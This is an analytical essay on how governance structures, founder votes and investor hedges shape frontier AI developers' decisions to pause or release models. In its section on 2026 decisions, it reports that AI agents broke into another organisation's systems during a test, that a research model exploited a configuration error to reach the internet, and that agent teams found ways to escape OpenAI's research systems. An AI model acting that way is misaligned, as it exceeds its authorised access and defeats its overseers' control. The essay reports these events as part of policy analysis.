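The trust provides this check only indirectly. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that the trust can't fire the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. The trust also has no published power to stop a release. If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Friday, they would have four days to persuade the directors they had elected to stop the release, or to replace those directors.

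Those directors have some economic exposure, even though the trustees are supposed to have none. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The ownership table in the prospectus, as reported by Financial Express, lists 176,050 shares for Narasimhan, worth about $14.6 million at the offer price, and 9,410 for Liddell, worth about $780,000. Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more.

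The same table lists no shares for Yasmin Razavi, the director from Spark Capital. Funds she helps manage own Anthropic shares, but she disclaims ownership of those shares. Partners in venture capital firms usually receive part of their funds' profits, so someone checking a director's exposure should look at the firm's holdings as well as the director's own.

### The founders' votes and their shares

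Anthropic's first draft of its prospectus had no founder share, according to a comparison of the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*. Anthropic later added the Founder LLC's 50.1% of the general vote, with no expiry date. The founders' voting rights don't depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing more shares won't dilute those rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

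Each of the seven founders has one vote within the Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore direct the whole 50.1%. The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the board's nominating committee under an exemption from the Nasdaq rule requiring the committee's members to be independent.

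The founders' exposure comes from their ordinary shares. The ownership table lists each founder with between 237 million and 241 million shares after the sales in the offering, including some options and unvested stock. Together the founders hold about 1.67 billion shares, excluding 4.6 million that Dario Amodei can vote but charitable funds own.

The founders hold 22% of the Class A shares, as Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reports, and a much smaller share of the whole company. Some press reports give the 22% without saying that it covers only Class A. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) puts the total after the offering at about 13.20 billion shares. According to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), the underwriters then used their option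 to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to about 13.35 billion.

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The table shows their combined position before and after that gift, assuming they have not yet donated any of the shares in the ownership table.

| | Before the gift | After the gift |
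| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' shares | 1.67 billion | 335 million |
| Value at $83 a share | $139 billion | $28 billion |
| Share of the company | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Share if all staff options and reserved shares are counted | About 9% | About 2% |
| Founder LLC's share of the general vote | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Percentage points of the vote for each 1% of the company | 4 | 20 |

The fourth row uses Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion for all the shares that could exist, which implies about 18 billion shares.

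The founders are empty voters by Hu and Black's definition. For every $1 billion Anthropic loses in value, they together lose $125 million before the gift and $25 million after it. Four founders who agree on a vote can direct the 50.1% while together owning about 7% of the company, or 1.4% after the gift.

These percentages don't show how much the money matters to the founders. Each would still have about $4 billion of Anthropic shares after the gift, and each received about $280 million from the offering. Someone that rich may care much less than an ordinary investor about a 10% fall in the share price, or may care a great deal about winning.

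The pledge may also reduce the founders' exposure by less than the table suggests. At the offer price, about $111 billion would go to charity, and a founder who cares about the recipients has a reason to want the shares to be worth as much as possible when they are transferred. This motive, which is similar to that of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, could make the founders reluctant to accept a long pause even if they no longer expected to gain personally.

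A founder can give away shares and keep the votes through irrevocable proxies, as Dario Amodei has done. If every founder made the whole gift on those terms, the seven would still have about 61% of the general vote, including the Founder LLC's share, while owning 2.5% of the company. Without proxies, they would have about 52%. Nothing published suggests that the other founders plan to keep the votes, but the terms of future gifts are worth checking.

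### Who can overrule the trust

Under the original design of Anthropic's trust, a supermajority of stockholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", while Anthropic called it a "failsafe". This power left the final decision with stockholders, who had full economic exposure, and would have let them remove the trust if the trustees' caution cost them too much.

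Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust under the new arrangement. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on certain matters, presumably including overruling the trust. Outside investors can't win a general vote without the founders, so they probably can't end the trust on their own.

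Holders of Class E shares have a large economic exposure through their pay, although the shares themselves appear to carry votes without exposure. Freedom Bunker reports 1.77 billion employee options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.07 billion unvested stock units. At a share price of $83, the options gain or lose almost as much as shares do. The options and units were worth about $230 billion, well above the founders' $139 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost their holders about $24 billion. Some holders would forfeit part of their options or units by leaving before they vest.

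The change therefore took the override away from outside investors, but the employees who hold it still have money at stake. They may use it differently from investors, since they see safety problems sooner and some joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But if the trust's directors ordered a long pause, the people who could overrule them would bear much of the financial loss.

The protection the trust gives depends on how much of the employees' Class E vote the founders need to overrule it. If they need only a small part, they can probably overrule the trust whenever they are united, but if they need a large majority, a few hundred worried researchers might be able to stop them. This threshold is one of the first things to check in the charter when assessing the trust.

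Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL reports that when most founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders will need longer to replace them. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

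### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The main real-world test of this kind of control came on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four were outside directors with no equity in the company, and the fourth was Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Investors had no vote on the decision, and the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits.

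Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Many of the staff owned equity and had been expecting to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That deal was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

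Altman returned as chief executive within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff. Two of the three outside directors resigned.

OpenAI's directors had undisputed legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay or replace Microsoft's computers, and they lost. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss explains how this can happen. He uses the term "alignment stewards" for people without a financial interest who receive control so that they will protect the public. Investors, partners and founders supply money, computing power or knowledge that the company needs, so they can put pressure on the stewards. Even stewards who want exactly what society wants may give in if they expect the company to collapse otherwise.

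The crisis provides less clear evidence about safety decisions. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because of OpenAI's safety mission. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation. If they had delayed one model for a month and published their reasons, far fewer people might have threatened to resign.

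The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff and partners can defeat a board that has only formal control of a company, but weaker evidence that they would resist an ordinary delay. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a release without dismissing anyone. In 2023, the board had no separate body to do this.

After the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. She seems closer to the truth. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can elect most of Anthropic's board, and a company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive.

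Such a dismissal might not last longer than Altman's did. The founders and employees would have the same practical power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, and on Mowshowitz's reading they could also overrule the trust by a formal vote. A vote might be more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, but the trustees would still have little reason to expect to win.

### Whether guardians make a developer safer

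Fried and Reiter worry more that these bodies will do damage than that they will do nothing. They define "guardians" as people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer to nobody. They know of only three companies that have had guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. The arrangement worked for about two decades. Then in July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during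 the dispute. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently.

The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they themselves wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it happened again at OpenAI in 2023. The attempt to remove Altman nearly wiped out the investors and led to the directors losing control of the board. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with it.

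Two cases are too few to show how often guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that they always will. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Both sets of directors failed in their mission because someone stronger reversed their decision, so the problem may instead have been that they had too little power. The evidence from Ben & Jerry's more convincingly supports a narrower point, that a structure can work quietly for 20 years and then depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge when a serious conflict arises.

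Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could end the trust. They published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic's public prospectus described the new arrangement. If investors can no longer end the trust, Fried and Reiter's reason is much weaker. Investors still have some protection, because the founders and employees who can overrule the trust would lose money along with them.

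Weiss doubts that these structures do enough good to outweigh their drawbacks. Besides the pressure from insiders, he points to a problem of competence. A company may release an unsafe model because its managers want the profit or because they have failed to notice the danger, and removing the profit motive helps only in the first case. An outside director usually knows less about the model than the people who built it, and so could miss a real danger or block a harmless release.

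Weiss is also sceptical of capping investors' returns. OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which worked like the call option that limits the gain in a collar. Such a cap hardly affects an investor whose gains are far below it, and it doesn't stop a partner from profiting through a cloud contract. He adds that investors with capped gains may become unwilling to give up money now for a larger benefit later, as safety spending often requires. OpenAI replaced these capped interests with ordinary shares in 2025.

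Weiss argues that unusual structures may also deter the investors and skilled workers that a developer needs to work responsibly. Anthropic's listing is evidence against this, at least for a very successful company. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, yet investors sought nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. A smaller developer with slower growth might find investors harder to persuade.

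The high demand could also mean that investors don't expect the mission to cost them much. Mowshowitz, who is generally worried about AI risk, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do. If he is right, the trust would have to oppose the company's stated strategy as well as its financial interests to push for a unilateral pause.

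Competition limits what one guardian can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that if one developer gives up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, a rival without guardians will take it. This objection is strong when the danger comes from the technology itself, since a rival may build the same thing a few months later. If the danger comes from a fault in one company's model, the objection is weaker, because holding that model back prevents the harm regardless of what rivals do.

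These structures protect more reliably against hedged shareholders, who can't win control of either board, than against the founders or a partner that controls money or chips. The trust and the Foundation are most likely to affect safety when they disagree with management over something small enough that staff won't revolt, such as extra testing or a short delay. They would have much more trouble enforcing a long pause that the founders and employees opposed.

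## How a hedge changes the choice between pausing and releasing

A hedge can change which choice costs a holder less, even if the holder agrees with everyone else about the danger. Suppose the safety team at the invented developer, worth $1,000 billion, has doubts about a finished model. Pausing for more tests would cost the company 5% of its value. Releasing the model now would carry a 10% chance of an incident that would cost the company 70% of its value, an expected loss of 7%.

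An unhedged investor with $40 billion of the company's shares loses $2 billion if the company pauses. If the company releases, the investor has a 10% chance of losing $28 billion, an expected loss of $2.8 billion. The investor therefore has a financial reason to prefer the pause.

Now suppose the investor owns put options with a floor at 90% of the current share price. The pause still costs it $2 billion, because a 5% fall doesn't reach the floor. But an incident can cost it no more than $4 billion, so its expected loss from a release drops to $400 million. The investor now does better if the company releases the model, though its votes and view of the danger have not changed.

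The hedge has moved the other $2.4 billion of expected loss to whoever sold the options. The seller loses nothing if the company pauses, so it has three times as much to gain from a pause as an unhedged owner of the same shares, but it has no vote.

Unlike a floor, a swap reduces small and large losses in the same proportion. An investor with a swap on $30 billion of its shares still prefers the pause, but the pause saves it $200 million instead of $800 million. If the swap covers all its shares, the investor has no financial preference. If the swap covers $50 billion, the investor is net short and prefers whichever choice has the larger expected loss.

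### A supplier, a lender and a trustee

A supplier can prefer release without any hedge. Suppose it owns $50 billion of the developer's shares and would lose $2 billion of profit on sales during a pause. Pausing would cost it $4.5 billion, while releasing has an expected cost of $3.5 billion. It would prefer release whenever the lost profit exceeds $1 billion. But if an incident would also cost the supplier more than $10 billion in profit, for example by stopping large training runs across the industry, the supplier in this example would prefer to pause.

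Lenders face different risks. Suppose a bank has lent the developer $10 billion and would recover 40% of it after a default. A pause has a 2% chance of causing a default, because revenue falls while rent stays the same. Releasing has a 10% chance of leading to an incident, which would have a 50% chance of causing a default. The bank's expected loss is $120 million from pausing and $300 million from releasing, so it prefers the pause. If it has also bought credit default swaps on $20 billion of the developer's debt, it makes a net gain of $6 billion from a default and prefers release.

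The table gives each holder's expected gain or loss in billions of dollars, ignoring the cost of the hedges. The last two columns show the results when the chance of an incident is reduced to 5%.

| Holder | Pause | Release, 10% chance | Prefers | Release, 5% chance | Prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 billion of shares, no hedge | −2.0 | −2.8 | Pause | −1.4 | Release |
| Same shares, swap on $30 billion | −0.5 | −0.7 | Pause | −0.35 | Release |
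| Same shares, floor at 90% | −2.0 | −0.4 | Release | −0.2 | Release |
| Same shares, swap on $40 billion | 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 | Neither |
| Same shares, swap on $50 billion | +0.5 | +0.7 | Release | +0.35 | Pause |
| Supplier with $50 billion of shares | −4.5 | −3.5 | Release | −1.75 | Release |
| Bank with a $10 billion loan | −0.12 | −0.30 | Pause | −0.15 | Pause |
| Same bank, swaps on $20 billion | +0.12 | +0.30 | Release | +0.15 | Release |

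At a 5% chance of an incident, the unhedged investor prefers release. The net short investor would vote for the pause, which is safer, because it would lower the share price more than release would. The uninsured bank still prefers the pause, because its interest doesn't depend on how well the model sells. But if the developer were so short of cash that a pause had more than a 5% chance of causing a default, even this bank would prefer release at the original 10% chance of an incident.

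A trustee with no shares, loans or related interests has nothing to enter in the table. Its choice depends on its duty and on how much harm it expects outsiders to suffer.

### Harm that no holder bears

Suppose an incident would also do $500 billion of harm to outsiders that the company would never pay for. At a 5% chance of an incident, a release has an expected cost of $35 billion to the company and $25 billion to outsiders. A trustee that weighed both equally would prefer a pause costing $50 billion to a release with a total expected cost of $60 billion. An unhedged shareholder would count only the company's $35 billion and still prefer release, even if the harm to outsiders were ten times greater.

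The trustee must also count what the public loses by waiting. If a pause deprived customers of useful work worth more than $10 billion, the same trustee would choose release. Directors at OpenAI, who must set aside stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, would leave out the company's losses and compare only the harm and the benefit to the public.

Making the company liable for all the harm it causes would reduce the gap but not close it, because limited liability normally protects shareholders from debts the company can't pay. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of doing $5,000 billion of harm, and the company is liable for all of it. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can pay at most the $1,000 billion it is worth. Its owners' expected loss from releasing is therefore $20 billion, which is less than the $50 billion cost of pausing and would stay the same if the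 harm were twice as large.

Limited liability protects shareholders from losses beyond what the company can pay, so they have less financial reason to prevent those losses. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Limited liability works like a free put option with a floor at zero, and a shareholder who buys a put at 90% of the current share price raises that floor. Removing the hedge would restore the shareholder's financial reason to prevent losses, but only up to what the company can pay.

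### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, that the holder keeps its hedge until the outcome is clear, and that it cares only about its average gain or loss. The next table changes some of the numbers. Losses are percentages of the value of the holder's shares, with the loss from a pause listed before the loss from a release.

| Case | No hedge | Floor at 90% |
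| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 5 and 7, prefers pause | 5 and 1, prefers release |
| Chance of an incident is 60% | 5 and 42, prefers pause | 5 and 6, prefers pause |
| Pause costs 10%, because rivals take customers | 10 and 7, prefers release | 10 and 1, prefers release |
| Pause costs 3% because rivals pause too, and chance of an incident is 5% | 3 and 3.5, prefers pause | 3 and 0.5, prefers release |
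| Pause removes only half the danger | 8.5 and 7, prefers release | About 5.3 and 1, prefers release |

A holder should be indifferent when the chance of an incident equals

its loss from a pause ÷ its loss from an incident

which is about 7% without a hedge and 50% with the floor. The floor therefore changes the investor's preference only if the chance is between those figures. Below 7% both investors want to release, and above 50% both want to pause. The range is wide, but people assessing a new model could easily disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 20%, so an outsider may not be able to tell a hedged investor's self-interest from an honest difference of opinion.

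In this example, a floor changes the investor's choice only if it is above 50% of the current price. Under the non-recourse loan discussed earlier, which has a floor at 40%, the borrower would still expect to lose 6% from a release and would therefore prefer the pause.

A cap on gains can make a holder more cautious. Suppose a pause has no direct cost, but a release offers a 10% chance of a 50% gain as well as the 10% chance of a 70% loss. An unhedged investor expects to lose 2% from the release and prefers to pause. An investor with a collar limiting the holding to between 90% and 120% of its current value expects to gain 1% and prefers to release. If the cap is 105% instead, that investor expects to lose 0.5% and prefers to pause.

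Investors also differ in how much they fear a large loss. An investor with its whole fortune in the developer might consider every halving of its wealth equally bad. It would then prefer the pause whenever the chance of an incident was above about 4.3%, making it more careful than the unhedged investor in the table. This strengthens the case for giving votes to committed owners, though the investor's threshold still doesn't account for everyone else's losses.

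### OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most important work several times in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a test, an event known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

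OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyberattack capabilities. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

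In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape OpenAI's research systems and found several ways out, which the company said it had fixed. Outside evaluators at METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. They had not checked OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause probably made the systems safer, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured by how much.

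OpenAI's clearest decision against a release was to scrap the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026)). OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue from a better version.

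OpenAI presented all of these as its own decisions and has not said whether its board or the Foundation's safety committee voted on them. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, its role was to advise the full board, according to PBS NewsHour's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). The committee can now halt a release, but there is no published account of it using this power in 2026.

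OpenAI's staff make some of the fastest decisions about whether to pause. The company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026, but its public position on pausing was more guarded. Axios reported that in February it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Dario Amodei called for a slower industry in September, but Anthropic's prospectus made any slowdown conditional on competitors slowing down too.

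Anthropic has a commercial reason for that condition. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve later ones. In the example's terms, Anthropic expects a pause to cost much more if it pauses alone.

None of these accounts mentions an investor or lender pressing either company to pause, resume or release. That is weak evidence that none did, since a private call would leave no public record and both companies have reasons to present the decisions as their own. The pauses are also a poor test of a hedge's effect, because no investor in either company is known to have hedged, and pauses of 11 days or two weeks would give even a hedged investor little reason to object.

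### What suppliers and investors said in public

One supplier that also invests in AI developers publicly disagreed with the call to slow down, and another played down its effects. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said "not in the least" when asked whether the debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips (Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026)).

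Based on the example, we would expect a supplier with a large business and a smaller shareholding to take Huang's position. *AI stocks at risk?* in the Hindustan Times explains that slower development could reduce orders for chips, memory and data centres. But Huang's statement is not evidence that Nvidia used a contract or its shares to influence a decision, and he may have held the same view without any money at stake.

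Financial investors mostly doubted that the companies would slow down much. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. The asset manager Invesco was also sceptical and expected only a short-lived effect on the investment boom (*Are we slowing down AI progress?*). If other investors agreed, they had little reason to press for or against a slowdown they didn't expect.

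### SoftBank's share price in September

The fall in SoftBank's share price gives some evidence of what investors thought a slowdown would cost. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei and Altman called for slower development, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo. They closed 10.7% lower, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to those calls.

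Other news could also explain the fall in SoftBank's share price. Citing safety concerns, Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%*, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell OpenAI shares on a public market. Investors were also worried about SoftBank's debt and competition in AI, according to Mint.

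The fall in SoftBank's share price was probably about more than OpenAI. According to SoftBank's accounts, its holdings minus its debt were worth about ¥72 trillion at the end of June, including ¥14.6 trillion in OpenAI. If the share price moved in line with that total, a 10.7% fall would correspond to a loss of about ¥7.7 trillion. For OpenAI alone to explain that loss, investors would have had to cut their estimate of its value by more than half in a day. They more likely also marked down Arm, SoftBank's largest holding, and worried about refinancing.

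Shares in other AI suppliers also fell that day. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix was down about 5.4% during trading, and Broadcom fell 4.8%. But the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose nearly 14%. An investor who held AI shares and a large enough stake in CrowdStrike could have gained overall from the news, despite losing money on the AI shares.

None of these price changes directly measures the cost of a pause, because they also depend on how likely investors think one is. A 5% fall could mean that investors are certain of a pause that will lower the price by 5%, or that they see a one-in-four chance of a pause that would lower it by 20%.

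SoftBank is not known to have asked OpenAI to change course. It was under financial pressure, since it was meeting investors that week about a possible bond sale of $10–20 billion, according to Stanciuc. It still paid the last instalment of its investment in October, after OpenAI had paused training and scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's caution therefore did not cost it this money, but SoftBank may have been obliged to pay regardless of what it thought of the decision.

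### How a right could change the decision

Replacing directors usually takes months, which is too slow to affect most decisions about whether to pause or release. OpenAI's teams have half an hour to judge an alert, and its longest reported full pause lasted two weeks. A director chosen by an investor can still influence the budget for safety work or the choice of chief executive well before a dispute arises, but investors do not choose most of the directors at Anthropic or OpenAI.

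Investors can also threaten to leave. Selling shares to another investor takes no cash from the developer, but a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money later and reduces the value of employees' pay. An investor that also supplies chips or computing does more immediate damage if it withdraws them. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how effective a threat to resign can be. If the supplier has hedged its shares in the developer, carrying out its threat costs it less, because the bank bears the loss if the share price falls, but it would still lose the developer as a customer.

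Managers may also try to please investors without being asked. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they made their August decisions, which gave them a reason to avoid costly delays. This is only an inference from their incentives, and OpenAI's decision to put off its listing is evidence against it.

A funding condition based on revenue, like Google's at Anthropic, matters more when a developer withdraws a model from sale than when it pauses training, because customers can keep paying for existing models during a training pause. Anthropic also has time before it would need more money. The $131 billion it had before its listing would cover about 22 months of its computing and lease commitments at the rate due in the year to September 2027, although it has other expenses and later payments will be larger. The listing and private placement raised another $107 billion.

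Consent rights could matter most during a long pause. Suppose the hypothetical developer can continue its pause only by selling new shares, and the investor with $40 billion of stock can block the sale. If the investor refuses, the developer has to release the model to bring in revenue.

Without a hedge, refusing would raise the investor's expected loss from $2 billion to $2.8 billion, so the developer could reasonably doubt that the investor would carry out the threat. With a floor at 90%, refusing would cut the investor's expected loss from $2 billion to $400 million. The investor would then have a good reason to refuse, and the developer might have to offer it about $1.6 billion to change its mind.

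## Contract terms and laws that tie control to exposure

The hypothetical developer would not face that $1.6 billion demand if it had attached a condition to the investor's veto. For example, the contract could suspend the veto whenever the investor's net exposure falls below a set percentage of the company. This would stop an investor from selling most of the risk and keeping the veto, and it would not affect unhedged investors. Whether it works depends mainly on how the contract defines net exposure.

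### A veto that lapses below 2%

Suppose the minimum is 2%. The investor owns 4% of the developer, worth $40 billion, and has hedged the whole stake with the earlier collar, which has a floor at 90% and a cap at 120% of the current share price. The table shows the investor's net exposure under different definitions. In the last four rows, net exposure is the investor's gain or loss when the collar ends, divided by the change in the company's value.

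| Definition | Calculation | Net exposure | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares owned | $40 billion ÷ $1,000 billion | 4% | Kept |
| Delta with a year left | 4% × 0.28 | 1.1% | Suspended |
| Delta with a month left, same share price | 4% × 0.77 | 3.1% | Kept |
| Company loses 10% | $4 billion ÷ $100 billion | 4% | Kept |
| Company loses 40% | $4 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1% | Suspended |
| Company loses 70% | $4 billion ÷ $700 billion | 0.6% | Suspended |
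| Company gains 50% | $8 billion ÷ $500 billion | 1.6% | Suspended |

A clause that counts shares owned does not account for the collar, which was the weakness of SoftBank's nomination right at Alibaba. A clause based on delta suspends the veto when the investor signs the collar and restores it eleven months later, even though the investor has not traded since and the floor is still in place. The clause should therefore specify the outcomes that matter for the decision. The 70% fall matters most for a veto that could force a release.

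If the clause tested only one outcome, the investor could evade it by replacing the collar with options that cover only losses between 90% and 60% of the current price. If the company lost 70% of its value, the investor would lose $16 billion, or 2.3% of the total loss, and keep its veto. If the company lost 40%, the investor would bear only 1% of the loss. A better clause would test falls of 10%, 40% and 70% and use the investor's lowest share of the loss.

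The 2% minimum also takes the veto from some investors who do little harm. With a swap on $30 billion of its shares, the investor bears 1% of every loss and would lose its veto, but it still prefers a pause whenever an unhedged owner does. The investor with the collar bears 4% of the cost of a pause and 0.6% of the cost of an incident. That sevenfold difference raised its break-even chance of an incident from about 7% to 50%. A developer concerned mainly with safety decisions could set a lower minimum and limit the ratio between the two percentages. A limit of two would keep the break-even chance at or below about 14%.

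An investor could still cancel its hedge the day before a test and replace it the day after. To prevent this, the clause should require the investor to keep its exposure above the minimum from the request for consent until, say, a year after the decision. It should also cover hedges held by the investor's affiliates. A supply contract is harder to include because the two sides could argue for months about its value, which may be too long for a developer running out of cash. An accountant chosen in advance could settle such disputes quickly.

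Investors will want something in return for accepting the clause, such as a lower share price. The clause is probably still the best choice for a private developer, because it affects only the few holders with individual vetoes.

### Bans on hedging, and Anthropic's lock-up

A ban on hedging and pledging is easier to apply than a minimum exposure requirement because nobody has to calculate the investor's exposure. It prohibits puts, collars, swaps and loans secured on the shares. But it forces founders and early investors either to keep most of their wealth in one company or to sell shares they might have preferred to keep and hedge. It can also make borrowing more expensive for the investor.

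Investors can get around a ban on hedging by betting against something similar, such as another AI company or a stock index. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal. If it made up 3% of the index, an investor would have to sell $33 billion of index contracts to offset $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and would also be betting about $32 billion against the other companies. Banning every such trade would therefore be excessive, but a ban could reasonably allow hedges on broad indexes and forbid those on small groups of AI stocks.

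Lock-ups are the most common temporary ban on hedging. A typical American lock-up forbids selling the shares and also any swap or hedge that transfers the economic consequences of owning them. Anthropic's probably does too, but Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which sets out the dates and amounts in the prospectus, does not mention hedging. The lock-up agreements would show whether it is forbidden.

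Even with a hedging ban, Anthropic's lock-up would not cover the Class N shares that suppliers bought in the $26 billion private placement, about 313 million shares at the offer price. Securities law restricts their resale, but Nvidia or Broadcom could hedge them immediately unless its purchase agreement prevents it. Hedging would reduce a supplier's financial interest in Anthropic's value while leaving its supply contracts unchanged. It would not create an empty voter, because these shares carry no general vote.

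The founders' lock-up also loosens before it ends. Financial Express reports that they may transfer up to 29% of their covered shares after Anthropic's first-quarter results or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first. That would be mid-May 2027 at the latest. If the lock-up covers all the shares listed for them, they could transfer about 480 million, worth $40 billion at the offer price, and the Founder LLC would keep its 50.1% of the vote.

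Anthropic's staff face a limit that may last longer. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the amount, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days before selling. An employee who learned that the company was about to release a dangerous model could not quickly arrange a new sale. The SEC rule that gives these preset plans legal protection also doesn't cover anyone who takes out an offsetting hedge. Anthropic meant the policy to reduce insider trading, but it also keeps staff financially exposed to decisions they help make.

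### Unapproved transfers and special-purpose vehicles

Private developers can refuse to recognise a new shareholder. OpenAI (2025) warned that any direct or indirect transfer of its equity, including a pledge, is void without its written consent. SoftBank would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to pledge its OpenAI shares for the August loan. Anthropic (2026) published a similar warning in February, nine months before it listed. At the time, its bylaws required board approval for a transfer of stock or "any interest in" it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also barred special-purpose vehicles from holding its stock and said that forward contracts sold to the public might be worthless.

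The finance newsletter OnlyCFO stresses that a void transfer has no legal effect, whereas a voidable one stands until somebody challenges it. Transfer restrictions stop an unknown buyer from becoming a registered shareholder, but they also make it harder for staff and early investors to raise cash. A company can also accuse the wrong people when it enforces them. Anthropic named eight platforms in its warning and later removed four, according to The Next Web. The chief executive of Hiive, one of those four, said Anthropic had not contacted the platform first.

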